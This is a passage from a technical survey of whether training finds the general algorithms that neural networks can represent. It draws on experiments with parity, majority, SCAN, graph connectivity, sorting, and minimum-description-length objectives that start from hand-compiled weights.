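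The theorem also helps explain why networks that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones. Even if some setting of the weights works at every length, training would have to find it exactly. Transformers have a milder problem when they learn to identify a string's first bit. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than chance on 1,000-bit strings, because attention to the first position became diluted. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string's length, fixed this. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that the same change doesn't solve the problem for parity, where every position matters, at least when the change is made in the first layer.

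To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Among the networks that fitted parity, sharpness increased steadily with length. Sharpness was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly increased, for three other functions: the majority, the first bit, and the mean of the bits. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss fell to zero just as the sharpness jumped. When a transformer instead wrote out the parity of each prefix in turn, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

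They also trained transformers on part of the table of a random function of 10 bits. The networks filled in the rest of the table with a function of lower average sensitivity than the true one, and the effect was stronger with fewer training examples.

The successful runs at 25 bits show that transformers can learn the parity of all the bits at moderate lengths, but not how often training succeeds, because Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed. Their theorem is about very long strings and transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It describes the loss surface, not the path training takes across it. A steep, narrow minimum makes failure likely, but nobody has derived the failure rate from it.

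### Learning with trained and frozen attention

If the label depends on k unknown bits, a transformer has to attend to the right positions. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, asked whether gradient descent can learn to do this. They set the feed-forward part by hand to compute the parity from the average of the k selected bits, and trained only the k attention heads. Position encodings placed the n positions around a circle, and each head had to turn towards a relevant position.

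The theorem shows that training eventually succeeds, but not that it is efficient. For a given n, the loss shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. But that factor gets closer to 1 as n grows, so the bound on the number of steps increases in proportion to 2ⁿ, which is about a billion for 30 bits. Each step also uses the average over all 2ⁿ strings.

The current version of the paper, retitled *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025), proves a narrower theorem. Two trained heads can find two unknown bits in a single gradient step, with high probability over the random start. The network's output is fixed in advance as the negative product of the two heads' results. The theorem fits the gradient argument, because 100 bits contain only 4,950 pairs. When attention is spread evenly over n positions, the useful part of the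 gradient is about 1/n² in size, so the theorem uses a step size that grows at least as fast as n².

The 2025 version with k bits also covers frozen attention, where only the feed-forward part learns. With few heads, some bit gets little weight from every head on most strings, so the output can hardly respond to it. For example, with one frozen head, 1,000 bits, and feed-forward layers whose weight norms multiply to at most 10, there is a choice of relevant bits for which the loss is at least 0.90 whatever the feed-forward weights are. Always outputting 0 gives a loss of 1. A better optimiser wouldn't help, because the network can't represent the function without more heads or larger weights.

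### Majority over an unknown subset

*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the hidden-subset argument to majority. It states that transformers can't learn the majority of an unknown subset, such as 50 bits out of 100, in a polynomial number of gradient steps. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which every transformer learned majority perfectly.

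Ordinary majority uses all the bits, so there is no subset to find and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary gradient descent fails on majority over a hidden subset, because it assumes that the learner receives altered gradients. Whenever the true gradient differs from the average over all possible subsets by more than a small threshold, the learner gets the average instead. This changes little for parity, where the differences are almost always tiny, but for majority it can remove exactly the information that the learner needs.

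In majority, unlike in parity, each relevant bit is correlated with the label by itself. If the label is the majority of 50 bits, with bits and labels written as ±1, the correlation is about 0.11 for a relevant bit and zero for an irrelevant one. With 10,000 examples, the sampling error is about 0.01, so the relevant bits stand out. Gradient descent can use these correlations directly, because if a linear unit starts with all its weights at zero, the first gradient for each weight is proportional to the correlation between its bit and the label.

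The proof by Chen and colleagues also contains a mistake. According to one of its lemmas, if a string has at least k/2 bits of each kind, about half of the possible subsets of k bits have a majority of +1. A string of 100 bits with exactly 25 equal to −1 is a counterexample when k = 50. No subset of 50 bits can contain more than 25 of the −1s, and the paper counts ties as +1, so the majority is +1 for every subset.

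Kövér and colleagues trained transformers to compute the majority of a hidden subset of 5, 10, 20 or 50 bits out of 100, using ten different subsets of each size. These networks showed the same pattern of sensitivities as those that had learned ordinary majority, while networks trained on hidden parities resembled those that had failed to learn full parity.

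## When training fits the data, which algorithm has it found?

The failed parity runs were easy to recognize because the networks never fitted the data. A network that gets every training example right is harder to judge, because it may not be using the general algorithm that its weights could represent. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different functions that do about equally well on data like the training data. The sine-wave network's training was underspecified because training points in [0, 1] didn't constrain weights that affect the output only for inputs above 1.

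Two networks can also use different algorithms and still agree on every input. A small experiment on majority includes both situations.

### Majority in a one-layer transformer

A single attention head and a final linear unit can compute majority (whether more than half the bits are ones) with weights written by hand. Setting all the head's query and key weights to zero makes it attend equally to every position, so it outputs the fraction of ones. The linear unit then compares that fraction with ½.

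Elimadi (2026), in *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, trained ten transformers on 11-bit strings, each from a different random start. The networks are so small that two numbers describe each one's attention, the score between equal bits and the score between different bits. The two scores are the same in the hand-written solution, but in all ten trained networks they were about 0.55 for equal bits and −0.55 for different bits. Each bit therefore attended about three times as strongly to an equal bit as to a different one (e^1.1 ≈ 3). The networks still got every 301-bit test string right.

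The learned method works because it treats ones and zeros symmetrically. If half the bits are ones, averaging the head's output over all positions gives exactly ½, as equal attention does. If 60% are ones, the average is 0.62 instead of 0.60. The average is slightly too far toward the majority but never on the wrong side of ½, so the learned and written algorithms give the same answers here.

Training worked less well on strings of even length, which can contain equal numbers of ones and zeros. Elimadi labelled these ties 0. When about 22% of the training strings were ties, accuracy on 100-bit strings averaged 70.9%, compared with 95.8% when none were. Elimadi argues that this happens because ties provide no useful gradient and their arbitrary label conflicts with the learned method.

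A simpler explanation is that the data don't determine the threshold. With 12-bit strings and ties labelled 0, any threshold between 6/12 and 7/12 fits perfectly. A network with a threshold halfway between these, at 54.2% ones, will be wrong on 100-bit strings with 51 to 54 ones. These make up 28% of random 100-bit strings, so its accuracy would be 72%, close to what Elimadi measured. Without ties, any threshold between 5/12 and 7/12 fits, and the halfway point is ½, which is correct at every length.

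A preference for the halfway point would be an inductive bias, which is anything that makes training favour some of the functions that fit the data over others.

### Two programs for parity

Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to write programs that compute parity in different ways, then checked which one trained transformers resembled.

- The **step-by-step program** works from left to right. Once a position's left neighbour has finished, the position combines its own bit with the neighbour's parity and marks itself as finished. For 101, the parities are 1, 1 and 0, and the last one is the answer. This takes about one layer per bit.
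- The **counting program** needs only one layer and, like the RASP program for parity, looks up whether the number of ones is odd. To find that number, an attention head attends equally to a start token and to every one in the string. If there are k ones, the start token gets 1/(k + 1) of the attention, which determines k.

The training strings had up to 20 bits, and the researchers tested generalisation on strings of 21 to 40 bits. They first removed every rule that the programs never use on the training strings, because the training data do not constrain the weights for those rules. The step-by-step program keeps 7 rules and still works at any length. The counting program keeps 31 rules but has no entries for more than 20 ones. A variant of the step-by-step program that uses absolute position numbers fails at positions beyond those in the training strings.

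Shaw and colleagues then trained networks in two ways. In one, they compiled the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward layers, using the values that a program computes at every step. In the other, they trained whole transformers on the correct answers alone. These transformers had 8 or 40 layers, with or without weights shared across layers.

| What the network was trained on | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
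|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the step-by-step program | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps of its variant with absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Steps of the counting program | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Answers only, relative positions | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| Answers only, absolute positions | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |

The networks trained on answers alone behaved like the counting program. Those with relative positions got some longer strings right, but only when the number of ones had occurred in training. Once a string had slightly more than 20 ones, they gave the same answer whether the number was odd or even.

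An 8-layer network has too few layers to run the step-by-step program on 20 bits, but a 40-layer network has enough for all the test strings. The 40-layer networks still didn't generalise, so training didn't favour the program with fewer rules. Shaw and colleagues suggest it favours algorithms that need fewer layers.

This evidence comes from the networks' answers, not from inspecting their weights. Any method that memorises a separate answer for each number of ones would fail in the same way. The results with absolute positions are less informative, because position encodings that training never used could disrupt either program.

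### Deep networks that fit SCAN with two layers

The SCAN results show the same pattern on a larger task. One of SCAN's hardest test sets has longer action sequences than the training set, and the others combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. The compiled ALTA program still solves them even without the rules that the training examples don't use, so the training data exercise every rule that a network would need.

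Shaw and colleagues trained transformers whose encoder and decoder each had between 2 and 256 layers. All of them fitted the training set, but none scored above 13% on any of these test sets. Extra depth didn't help, and in one series of networks with shared weights, accuracy on longer sequences fell from 11% with two layers to 5% with 256. Since two layers in each half were enough to fit the training data, some other method fits it with far fewer layers than the compiled program needs.

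The compiled network has only an encoder and uses extra tokens as memory, so its architecture differs from that of the trained networks. This makes the comparison less direct than Springer and Kenyon's for the Game of Life.

Pretraining on large amounts of text didn't solve the problem for two language models from 2024 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned both on SCAN. The models scored 12% and 18% on longer sequences, and their wrong answers often reproduced patterns from the training set. Rewarding correct final answers raised the scores to at most 23%.

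Different training data may help more. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, a system that scored 99.6% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN's own examples. MIRAGE's design also differs from a standard transformer's, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) varied the data directly in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. One of their tests comes from COGS, in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects. In the test, they appear as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." When they added other kinds of noun phrase to the training set, the transformers did better on this test. They also made more than a hundred variants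 of SCAN. Transformers generalised better to both new words and new structures when the data contained more ways of building each type of phrase. The poor scores on the original datasets therefore don't show that transformers are unable to learn such rules.

### Finding paths in a graph

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, traced the method a network learned back to particular training examples. The network is given a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them, and has to predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them.

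The input is a matrix A with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j are linked or are the same node, and a 0 otherwise. The entry for i and j in Aᵏ, the product of k copies of A, is positive exactly when a path of at most k links connects the two nodes. An attention layer multiplies queries by keys and the result by values, so it can combine three copies of its input. One layer can therefore compute A³, and a second can compute (A³)³ = A⁹. With L layers, a transformer can follow paths of up to 3^L links.

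The researchers proved that this limit is exact for a simplified transformer with no negative weights. In this design, ReLU replaces softmax, and each layer places its output beside the earlier values instead of adding it to them. For any choice of weights, an L-layer network of this kind fails on some graph that has two connected nodes 3^L + 1 links apart. In experiments, two-layer networks were reliable for distances up to 9 links and three-layer networks up to 27, even though their weights could be negative.

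Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of a link. The transformers got almost every new random graph completely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. Two layers are enough for these chains, whose longest path has nine links. The transformers also failed on graphs made of two separate ten-node groups with every node linked to all the others in its group, where no path needs more than one link.

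This happened because the networks relied partly on the number of links at each node. In random graphs, two nodes that each have many links usually have a path between them. In the two-group graph, every node has nine links, but more than half of all pairs have no path between them.

In the simplified transformer, the weights split into a part that follows paths and a part that counts links, provided that the numbering of the nodes makes no difference to any layer. Different training graphs strengthen different parts:

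- If a graph has separate pieces, counting links can wrongly connect them. The gradient then weakens the counting part.
- If a graph has connected nodes more than 3^L links apart, the path-following part can't connect them. Counting links is then the only way to reduce the loss, and the gradient strengthens it.

This suggests that a simple remedy is to train only on graphs with distances the network can handle. When Ye and colleagues did this, the path-following part grew to nearly 100% of the simplified network's weights, measured by squared size. The remedy also worked for ordinary two-layer transformers, which could solve the two-chain graphs and did better on the two-group graphs after training on random graphs with distances of at most 9.

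The cut-off on distances in the training graphs has to match the longest path the network can follow, which is 3 links for a one-layer network. When the training graphs had distances of at most 2, the network learned to handle short chains but not longer ones. With distances of up to 4, it did poorly on both. A limit of 3 gave the best results overall, and including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

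In this case, training on less of the task produced a more general solution. But the researchers could choose the right graphs only because they already knew the algorithm and how far it could reach with a given number of layers.

### Statistical cues in logic problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues had earlier found a task in which removing the misleading cues seemed impractical (*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, 2022). They gave BERT, an early transformer language model, problems made of facts, if–then rules and a query. For example, from the fact "kind" and the rules "if kind, brave" and "if brave, calm", one can derive "calm" in two steps.

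The researchers first wrote weights for BERT by hand. One layer reads the problem, and later layers each apply all the rules once. This network solved every problem that needed up to ten steps. They then trained BERT on problems that needed at most six, which they generated in two ways:

- **Rules first:** choose facts and rules at random, then work out which statements follow.
- **Answers first:** decide at random which statements are true, then choose facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

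Both methods can generate every problem in the allowed range. The network trained on rules-first problems correctly answered 95.5% of new six-step rules-first problems, but only 57.3% of the answers-first ones. A network trained on both kinds scored 95.6% on the mixture, but 55.2% on problems from a slightly changed answers-first method that gave more statements several possible proofs.

The number of rules in a problem partly predicts its answer. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". Among rules-first problems, the answer is "true" about half the time when there are 38 rules and 93% of the time when there are 80. Zhang and colleagues built a training set in which true and false answers were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. With this training set, accuracy on six-step answers-first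 problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

Other cues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules. Balancing three cues at once would have required generating at least 56 times as many problems, and more complicated cues would still have remained. The researchers concluded that learning to reason from data is difficult.

Their experiments support the narrower claim that training didn't find the correct algorithm with this model and this amount of data, even though that algorithm would have had a lower loss. The cues aren't perfectly reliable, so the training data contained evidence against them, and even on familiar problems the rules-first network got 4.5% of the six-step ones wrong. The later work on graphs also shows that removing the examples that reward a shortcut can sometimes weaken it, without balancing every cue.

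### How data and starting weights decide

In most of these tasks, several algorithms fit the training data about equally well, and the training procedure's inductive bias determined which one the model learned. Shaw and colleagues suggested that training tends to find algorithms that need fewer layers, and an experiment on tracking the order of objects through a series of shuffles is consistent with this. A transformer can combine the shuffles one at a time, which takes a layer for each, or it can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only three layers for eight shuffles. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found the pairing method in trained language models and no sign of the one-at-a-time method.

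The models used two versions of the pairing method. Some first computed whether the shuffles amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. This version tended to be less reliable on long sequences. Which version a model learned varied randomly between training runs, but the researchers could influence this by first training the model on a related task.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved that the variety of the training data can decide which algorithm a network learns in a simple copying task. A trigger token appears twice, and the network has to repeat the token that followed its first appearance. In every training sequence, ℓ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another ℓ come between the answer and the second trigger. A network can therefore find the answer by searching for the earlier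 trigger or by using the second trigger's position. If ℓ is 10, the second trigger is at position 23 and the answer is at position 12. Both methods are always right in training, but the positional one fails when the two gaps differ.

Examples with different values of ℓ all strengthen the same link to the earlier trigger, whereas each value of ℓ strengthens a different link between positions. Varied gaps therefore dilute the positional method. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, the measure that matters is

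R = (largest value of q_ℓ/ℓ) / (sum of all the q_ℓ/ℓ).

If every sequence has ℓ = 10, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 10 to 19, R is 0.14. When R is below a threshold, the network learns to search for the trigger and works for all gaps. When R is above the threshold, it fails on some sequences. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens, because more of them dilute the search method. The proof covers a one-layer transformer after a single large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices, but experiments with ordinary training showed a similar change.

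Random starting weights can also determine which algorithm training finds, although networks with different trained weights sometimes use the same one. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes three networks that learned the same prediction task from different starting weights. Their trained weights differed substantially, but each network relied on a three-dimensional part of its activations that encoded the same information in all three.

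In a sorting task, the starting weights affected which algorithm training found. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 distinct numbers, a task that needs only one attention layer. In one set of 100 random starts, with numbers from 1 to 128, 26% of the networks came to depend on both attention layers and the rest used only the first. All of them sorted 16 numbers perfectly, but only the networks that used both layers could sort longer lists.

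The networks with one attention layer had trouble with numbers that were close together, and couldn't sort consecutive numbers even in short lists. Their high accuracy on random lists of 16 numbers hid this weakness because close numbers are rare in such lists. Close numbers are more common in longer lists drawn from the same range.

A small change to the random starting weights was enough to control whether a network used both layers. The starting weights in both layers normally had a standard deviation of 0.010. Raising this to 0.013 in the second layer made every network use both layers, while raising it to 0.012 in the first layer meant that none did. This may be because the layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and learns to do the task first.

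These results complicate the idea that training favours fewer layers, since a quarter of the networks used a layer they didn't need. Using both layers isn't always better. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, those that used only one attention layer did better on longer lists than those that used both. The networks that used both made mistakes when many numbers were close to the smallest, which happens more often as lists get longer.

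## Does training stay at a correct solution if it starts there?

In the sorting experiment, a small change to the random starting weights determined which algorithm a network learned. A more drastic test is to start training from weights that already solve the task. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) traces the idea to adaptive neural compilation, which sets a network's weights from a program and then trains it further.

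### What a correct start can reveal

When training from random weights ends at a flawed network, gradient descent may have failed to reach correct weights that score better on the objective (the loss plus any penalty on the weights). Or the flawed network may score better, in which case even a perfect optimiser would not return the correct weights. If we write the correct weights by hand, we can compute the objective for both networks to tell which happened.

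Continuing training from the correct weights can help show whether the objective or the optimiser is at fault. If the objective falls while performance on new inputs gets worse, the objective is at fault, because flawed weights achieve a lower value than the correct ones. If the objective rises, the optimiser is at fault, often because its steps are too large. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026) describes a network that had correctly located the best operating point of a plant. Training it further on a different kind of measurement moved its estimate away from that point, and a smaller step size reduced the drift. So drift alone doesn't prove that the objective is wrong.

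### Description length as an objective

The usual penalties depend on the size of the weights. An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of their absolute values to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of their squares, where λ sets the strength. The minimum description length (MDL) principle penalises information instead. It selects the network H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the training data with the help of its predictions. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which adds up −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to each correct answer.

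The first term depends on how one writes down a weight. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) uses fractions, with one bit for the sign and 2k + 1 bits for each numerator or denominator of k binary digits. The weight 0.4, or 2/5, takes 13 bits. The weight 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57 bits, although L1 and L2 penalise it less because it is smaller. The difference matters because a small weight can store a lot of information in its digits.

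Suppose a network stores a probability as a single weight. The true value is 3/10, but the event happened in 310 of 1,000 training examples. Changing the weight from 3/10 to 31/100 would shorten the encoded data by 0.3 bits but lengthen the encoded weight by 12 bits, so the weight stays at 3/10 under MDL. Minimizing cross-entropy alone would move it to 31/100. If the same proportion held in 100,000 examples, the change would shorten the encoded data by 34 bits, more than the 12 bits it adds to the weight, so minimizing description length would also move the weight to 31/100.

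A short description also guarantees a limit on the number of examples needed to learn a function. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most 2ᵏ functions have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so few functions with short descriptions could fit the data by luck. If the true function has a k-bit description, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to k/ε. This guarantee covers new examples from the same distribution as the training data, but not longer inputs.

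### A hand-built network that counts

Lan and colleagues studied the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings contain some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They built an LSTM by hand, a recurrent network whose gates can update or preserve its memory. The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. One memory cell adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b, so for every n it reaches zero when the string should end.

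They also trained the same architecture from random weights, using 3,360 combinations of settings and random seeds. The best network, trained on strings with at most 21 a's, worked up to n = 72 and failed at 73 because its count slowly leaked. On strings up to n = 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

They then compared the objectives. The table gives the lowest value they found in the region around each network:

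| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Cross-entropy is nearly the same for the two networks, L1 and L2 are lower for the flawed one, and only MDL is lower for the correct one. The L2 gap is so large partly because the hand-built network uses weights of 127 and 254 to keep its gates fully open or shut. Weights of 20 and 40 would work almost as well and reduce its L2 value to roughly 1,000, which is still far above the flawed network's 42.3.

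Lan and colleagues plotted each objective along two random directions through a parameter space of about a hundred dimensions, but didn't train from the hand-built weights. With an L1 or L2 penalty, the lowest point on the plot was away from the hand-built network. Under L1, the best nearby point still had perfect accuracy at a penalty strength of λ = 0.1, but had zero accuracy at λ = 1.

With MDL, the lowest point on the plot was the hand-built network itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random step turns a simple weight like 127 into a long fraction, which MDL penalizes. Almost any network with simple weights would therefore look like a minimum on such a plot, whether or not it was correct. The comparison with the trained network is more informative.

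### Six languages under genetic search

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) continued training from correct solutions. For each of six languages, they started with a "golden" recurrent network whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. They built two of these networks by hand, took three from earlier work and found one by automatic search.

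Most of their experiments used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to copies of a network and tends to keep the copies that score better. It needs no gradient, so it can minimise description length, which jumps as a weight changes. In one experiment, the algorithm started with copies of the golden network and could change only the weights. The table shows how far the resulting networks' loss on test strings was above the lowest possible value:

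| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Balanced brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Balanced brackets, two kinds | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Nested sums, like ((1+1)+1) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| Toy English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

The objectives give nearly the same results on the first two languages. On the harder ones, the networks selected without MDL overfitted, matching the training strings better than the true probabilities do but predicting new strings worse. The runs without a penalty still limited description length to three times that of the golden network, so the networks couldn't memorise every training string.

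In another experiment, the algorithm could also add and remove units. The loss for aⁿbⁿ then ended 11.4% too high with L2 and 13.0% too high without a penalty. With MDL, the loss stayed within about 2% on all six languages. MDL also shortened the description of the network for nested sums from 967 bits to 431 without making the network's predictions worse.

But training with MDL didn't always keep an exact solution. For strings with two kinds of brackets, it saved 252 bits by moving to a network whose test loss was 2.0% too high. For toy English, it ended at a network that gave some possible next symbols a probability of zero. Some of the golden networks that Abudy and colleagues started with, including those for aⁿbⁿ and one kind of bracket, came from earlier searches for short descriptions, so it isn't surprising that MDL left those two almost unchanged.

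### Gradient descent from the golden networks

Gradient descent allowed a narrower test. Three of the languages needed golden networks with operations such as rounding down, which provide no usable gradient, and description length itself isn't differentiable. Abudy and colleagues therefore tested only the other three languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty. They trained each network for 1,000 passes through the data, using the optimiser Adam and λ = 1 for the penalties. The table again shows the excess test loss:

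| Language | At the start | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Balanced brackets, one kind | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

All nine runs moved away from the golden solution and ended with a higher test loss. Without a penalty, the change was at most 0.2 percentage points. The bracket network wasn't quite exact at the start, because its differentiable version only approximates the true probabilities.

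The training losses help to explain the drift. Without a penalty, the loss fell for all three languages, from 1,532.3 to 1,529.5 bits for aⁿbⁿ, because the new weights matched accidental frequencies in the sample more closely. More data would reduce this effect.

The L1 or L2 penalty raised the loss on the training strings in five of the six runs, while the weights got slightly smaller. A weaker penalty would have changed the networks less, but Abudy and colleagues tried only one strength. Their conclusion that MDL selects perfect solutions "independently of the optimization algorithm" goes further than their evidence, since they couldn't combine MDL with gradient descent.

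### Why a small penalty can break a counter

A smooth loss has zero slope at its minimum, so even a weak L2 penalty moves the weights away from it. For example, (w − 1)² is lowest at w = 1, but (w − 1)² + λw² is lowest at w = 1/(1 + λ), which is about 0.99 when λ = 0.01.

A small error in a weight can matter a great deal in a counter. A memory cell that multiplies its old value by u, then adds 1 for an a or subtracts 1 for a b, counts exactly only if u = 1. With u = 0.99, the cell ends at −0.09 after three a's and three b's, which is close enough to zero that the error is barely visible on short training strings. But after 100 a's, the cell takes only about 49 b's to return to zero.

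*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) proves necessary and sufficient conditions for exact counting in linear networks with a single cell. Networks trained in the standard way generally didn't meet them. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) reports that ReLU networks occasionally reached good counting weights, but that gradient descent had difficulty finding them.

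Despite these failures, some penalties on weight size can still measure simplicity well. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights must be multiples of a fixed step. Such weights can't store information in extra digits, and every nonzero weight adds at least a fixed amount to the penalty. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Musat proved that the smallest possible penalty for that function, measured in units of the step size, grows like K/log₂K. A network with the smallest penalty is therefore close to the simplest one, but the theorem doesn't cover whether training would find it.

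### Parity from a compiled start

Shaw and colleagues (2025) designed an objective similar to MDL that gradient descent can minimise. Each weight has a range of likely values instead of a single value. The objective's model term measures, in bits, how much these ranges differ from a distribution shared by a group of weights. A weight that can vary freely adds almost no bits, and weights that cluster around a few common values add few.

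The researchers tested this objective on parity explicitly to distinguish a bad objective from a failed search. Their transformer had 42 layers, enough to run the step-by-step program on every test string. The training and test strings had the same lengths as in their earlier parity experiments.

| Starting weights | Objective | Model cost (bits) | Data cost (bits) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
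|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The total value of the new objective, which training minimises, is about 3,200 times lower at the compiled weights than at the weights training reached from a random start. The optimiser therefore failed to find anything comparable to the compiled weights. This rules out the explanation that the new objective is hardly better than the old one, which the two random starts alone might suggest.

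Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent didn't help. The number of bits needed to encode the network fell to 2.4 million, and the number needed to encode the data rose to 158,000. The total was slightly lower than with Adam, but accuracy on longer strings was only 49.6%. When two networks are both this far from the best total, the one with the lower total isn't necessarily better.

Parity provides very little signal for gradient descent, so Shaw and colleagues also tried a much easier task, copying four bits through a small network with 16 hidden units. Weights set by hand gave a total description length of 98.7 bits. Training from random weights also learned to copy the bits, but with a description length of at least 337 bits. The hand-written solution has 148 weights with only three different values (20, −10 and 0), which a shared distribution with several narrow peaks can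 describe in few bits. During training from random weights, the shared distribution collapsed to a single peak. Shaw and colleagues suggest that this collapse is one reason training fails to find the shorter solution, and that a different optimisation method might prevent it.

### Rules that the training data never use

Hand-written weights can also be correct on inputs that never occur in training. Shaw and colleagues proved two theorems about this situation when they introduced the ALTA compiler in 2024. The theorems cover the feed-forward weights of a compiled network trained on the values its program computes at every step. The training objective is the absolute error in those values plus α times the sum of the absolute weights.

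A set of ALTA's if–then rules is minimal for the training data if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change the program's result on some training input. The theorems are:

- If the rules are not minimal, the compiled weights are not a strict coordinate-wise local optimum of the objective.
- If the rules are minimal and α is between 0 and 1, the compiled weights are a strict coordinate-wise local optimum.

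"Strict coordinate-wise" means that any small change to a single weight makes the objective worse. Changing several weights together might still improve it. For example, starting from x = y = 0, x² + y² − 3xy rises if either x or y changes alone, but falls if both increase equally.

The counting program for parity shows how the first theorem works. One of its rules sets the answer to "odd" if there are 21 ones. If no training string has more than 20 ones, the hidden unit for this rule always outputs zero in training. Reducing one of the unit's output weights from 1 to 0.9 changes no training output and lowers the penalty by 0.1α, so gradient descent keeps shrinking the weight. Once the rule's output weights reach zero, the network wrongly gives its default answer, "even", for 21 ones.

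If α = 0, the weight has no gradient and stays at 1. The compiled network then keeps its correct answer for 21 ones, even though nothing in the training data supports it. A network that started from random weights would have no correct rule to keep. Staying at a correct solution can therefore hide a gap in the training data.

The second theorem holds because every rule is active on at least one training input. Changing one of a rule's output weights by a small amount t adds at least t to the error, while the penalty can fall by at most αt. Similar arguments cover the other weights. The theorem is consistent with the drift that Abudy and colleagues found under L1 and L2, because cross-entropy is smooth, whereas the absolute error |w − 1| has a sharp corner at its minimum, and a weak penalty can't move the weight away from it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training from random weights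 will reach the optimum.

### Is the data, the objective or the search at fault?

When a network could represent the correct solution but training doesn't produce it, three different failures are possible. Known correct weights make it possible to test for each:

| Failure | Test | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove every rule that the training data never use, or write a second program that fits the data | The reduced or second program is right on all the training data but wrong on the inputs of interest |
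| Objective | Compute the objective for the correct weights and for the trained ones, then continue training from the correct weights | The flawed weights score better, and the objective falls as training leaves the correct solution |
| Search | Compute the objective for the correct weights, then train from many random starts | The correct weights score better, but the random starts don't reach a comparable score |

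The data test needs no training, so it makes sense to run first. Removing unused rules isn't enough by itself, because the step-by-step program for parity passes the test and the counting program fits the same training strings. The choice between the two programs therefore depends on the objective and the search.

Correcting the training objective can expose a failure of search. With the ordinary loss, nothing in the parity experiment strongly favoured the program that works on longer strings. The description-length objective did favour it, but training still did not find it. The Game of Life is a simpler case of failed search, because the hand-written network fits the complete rule, yet the minimal network never learned that rule from most random starts.

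## When does gradient descent find a program a person could write?

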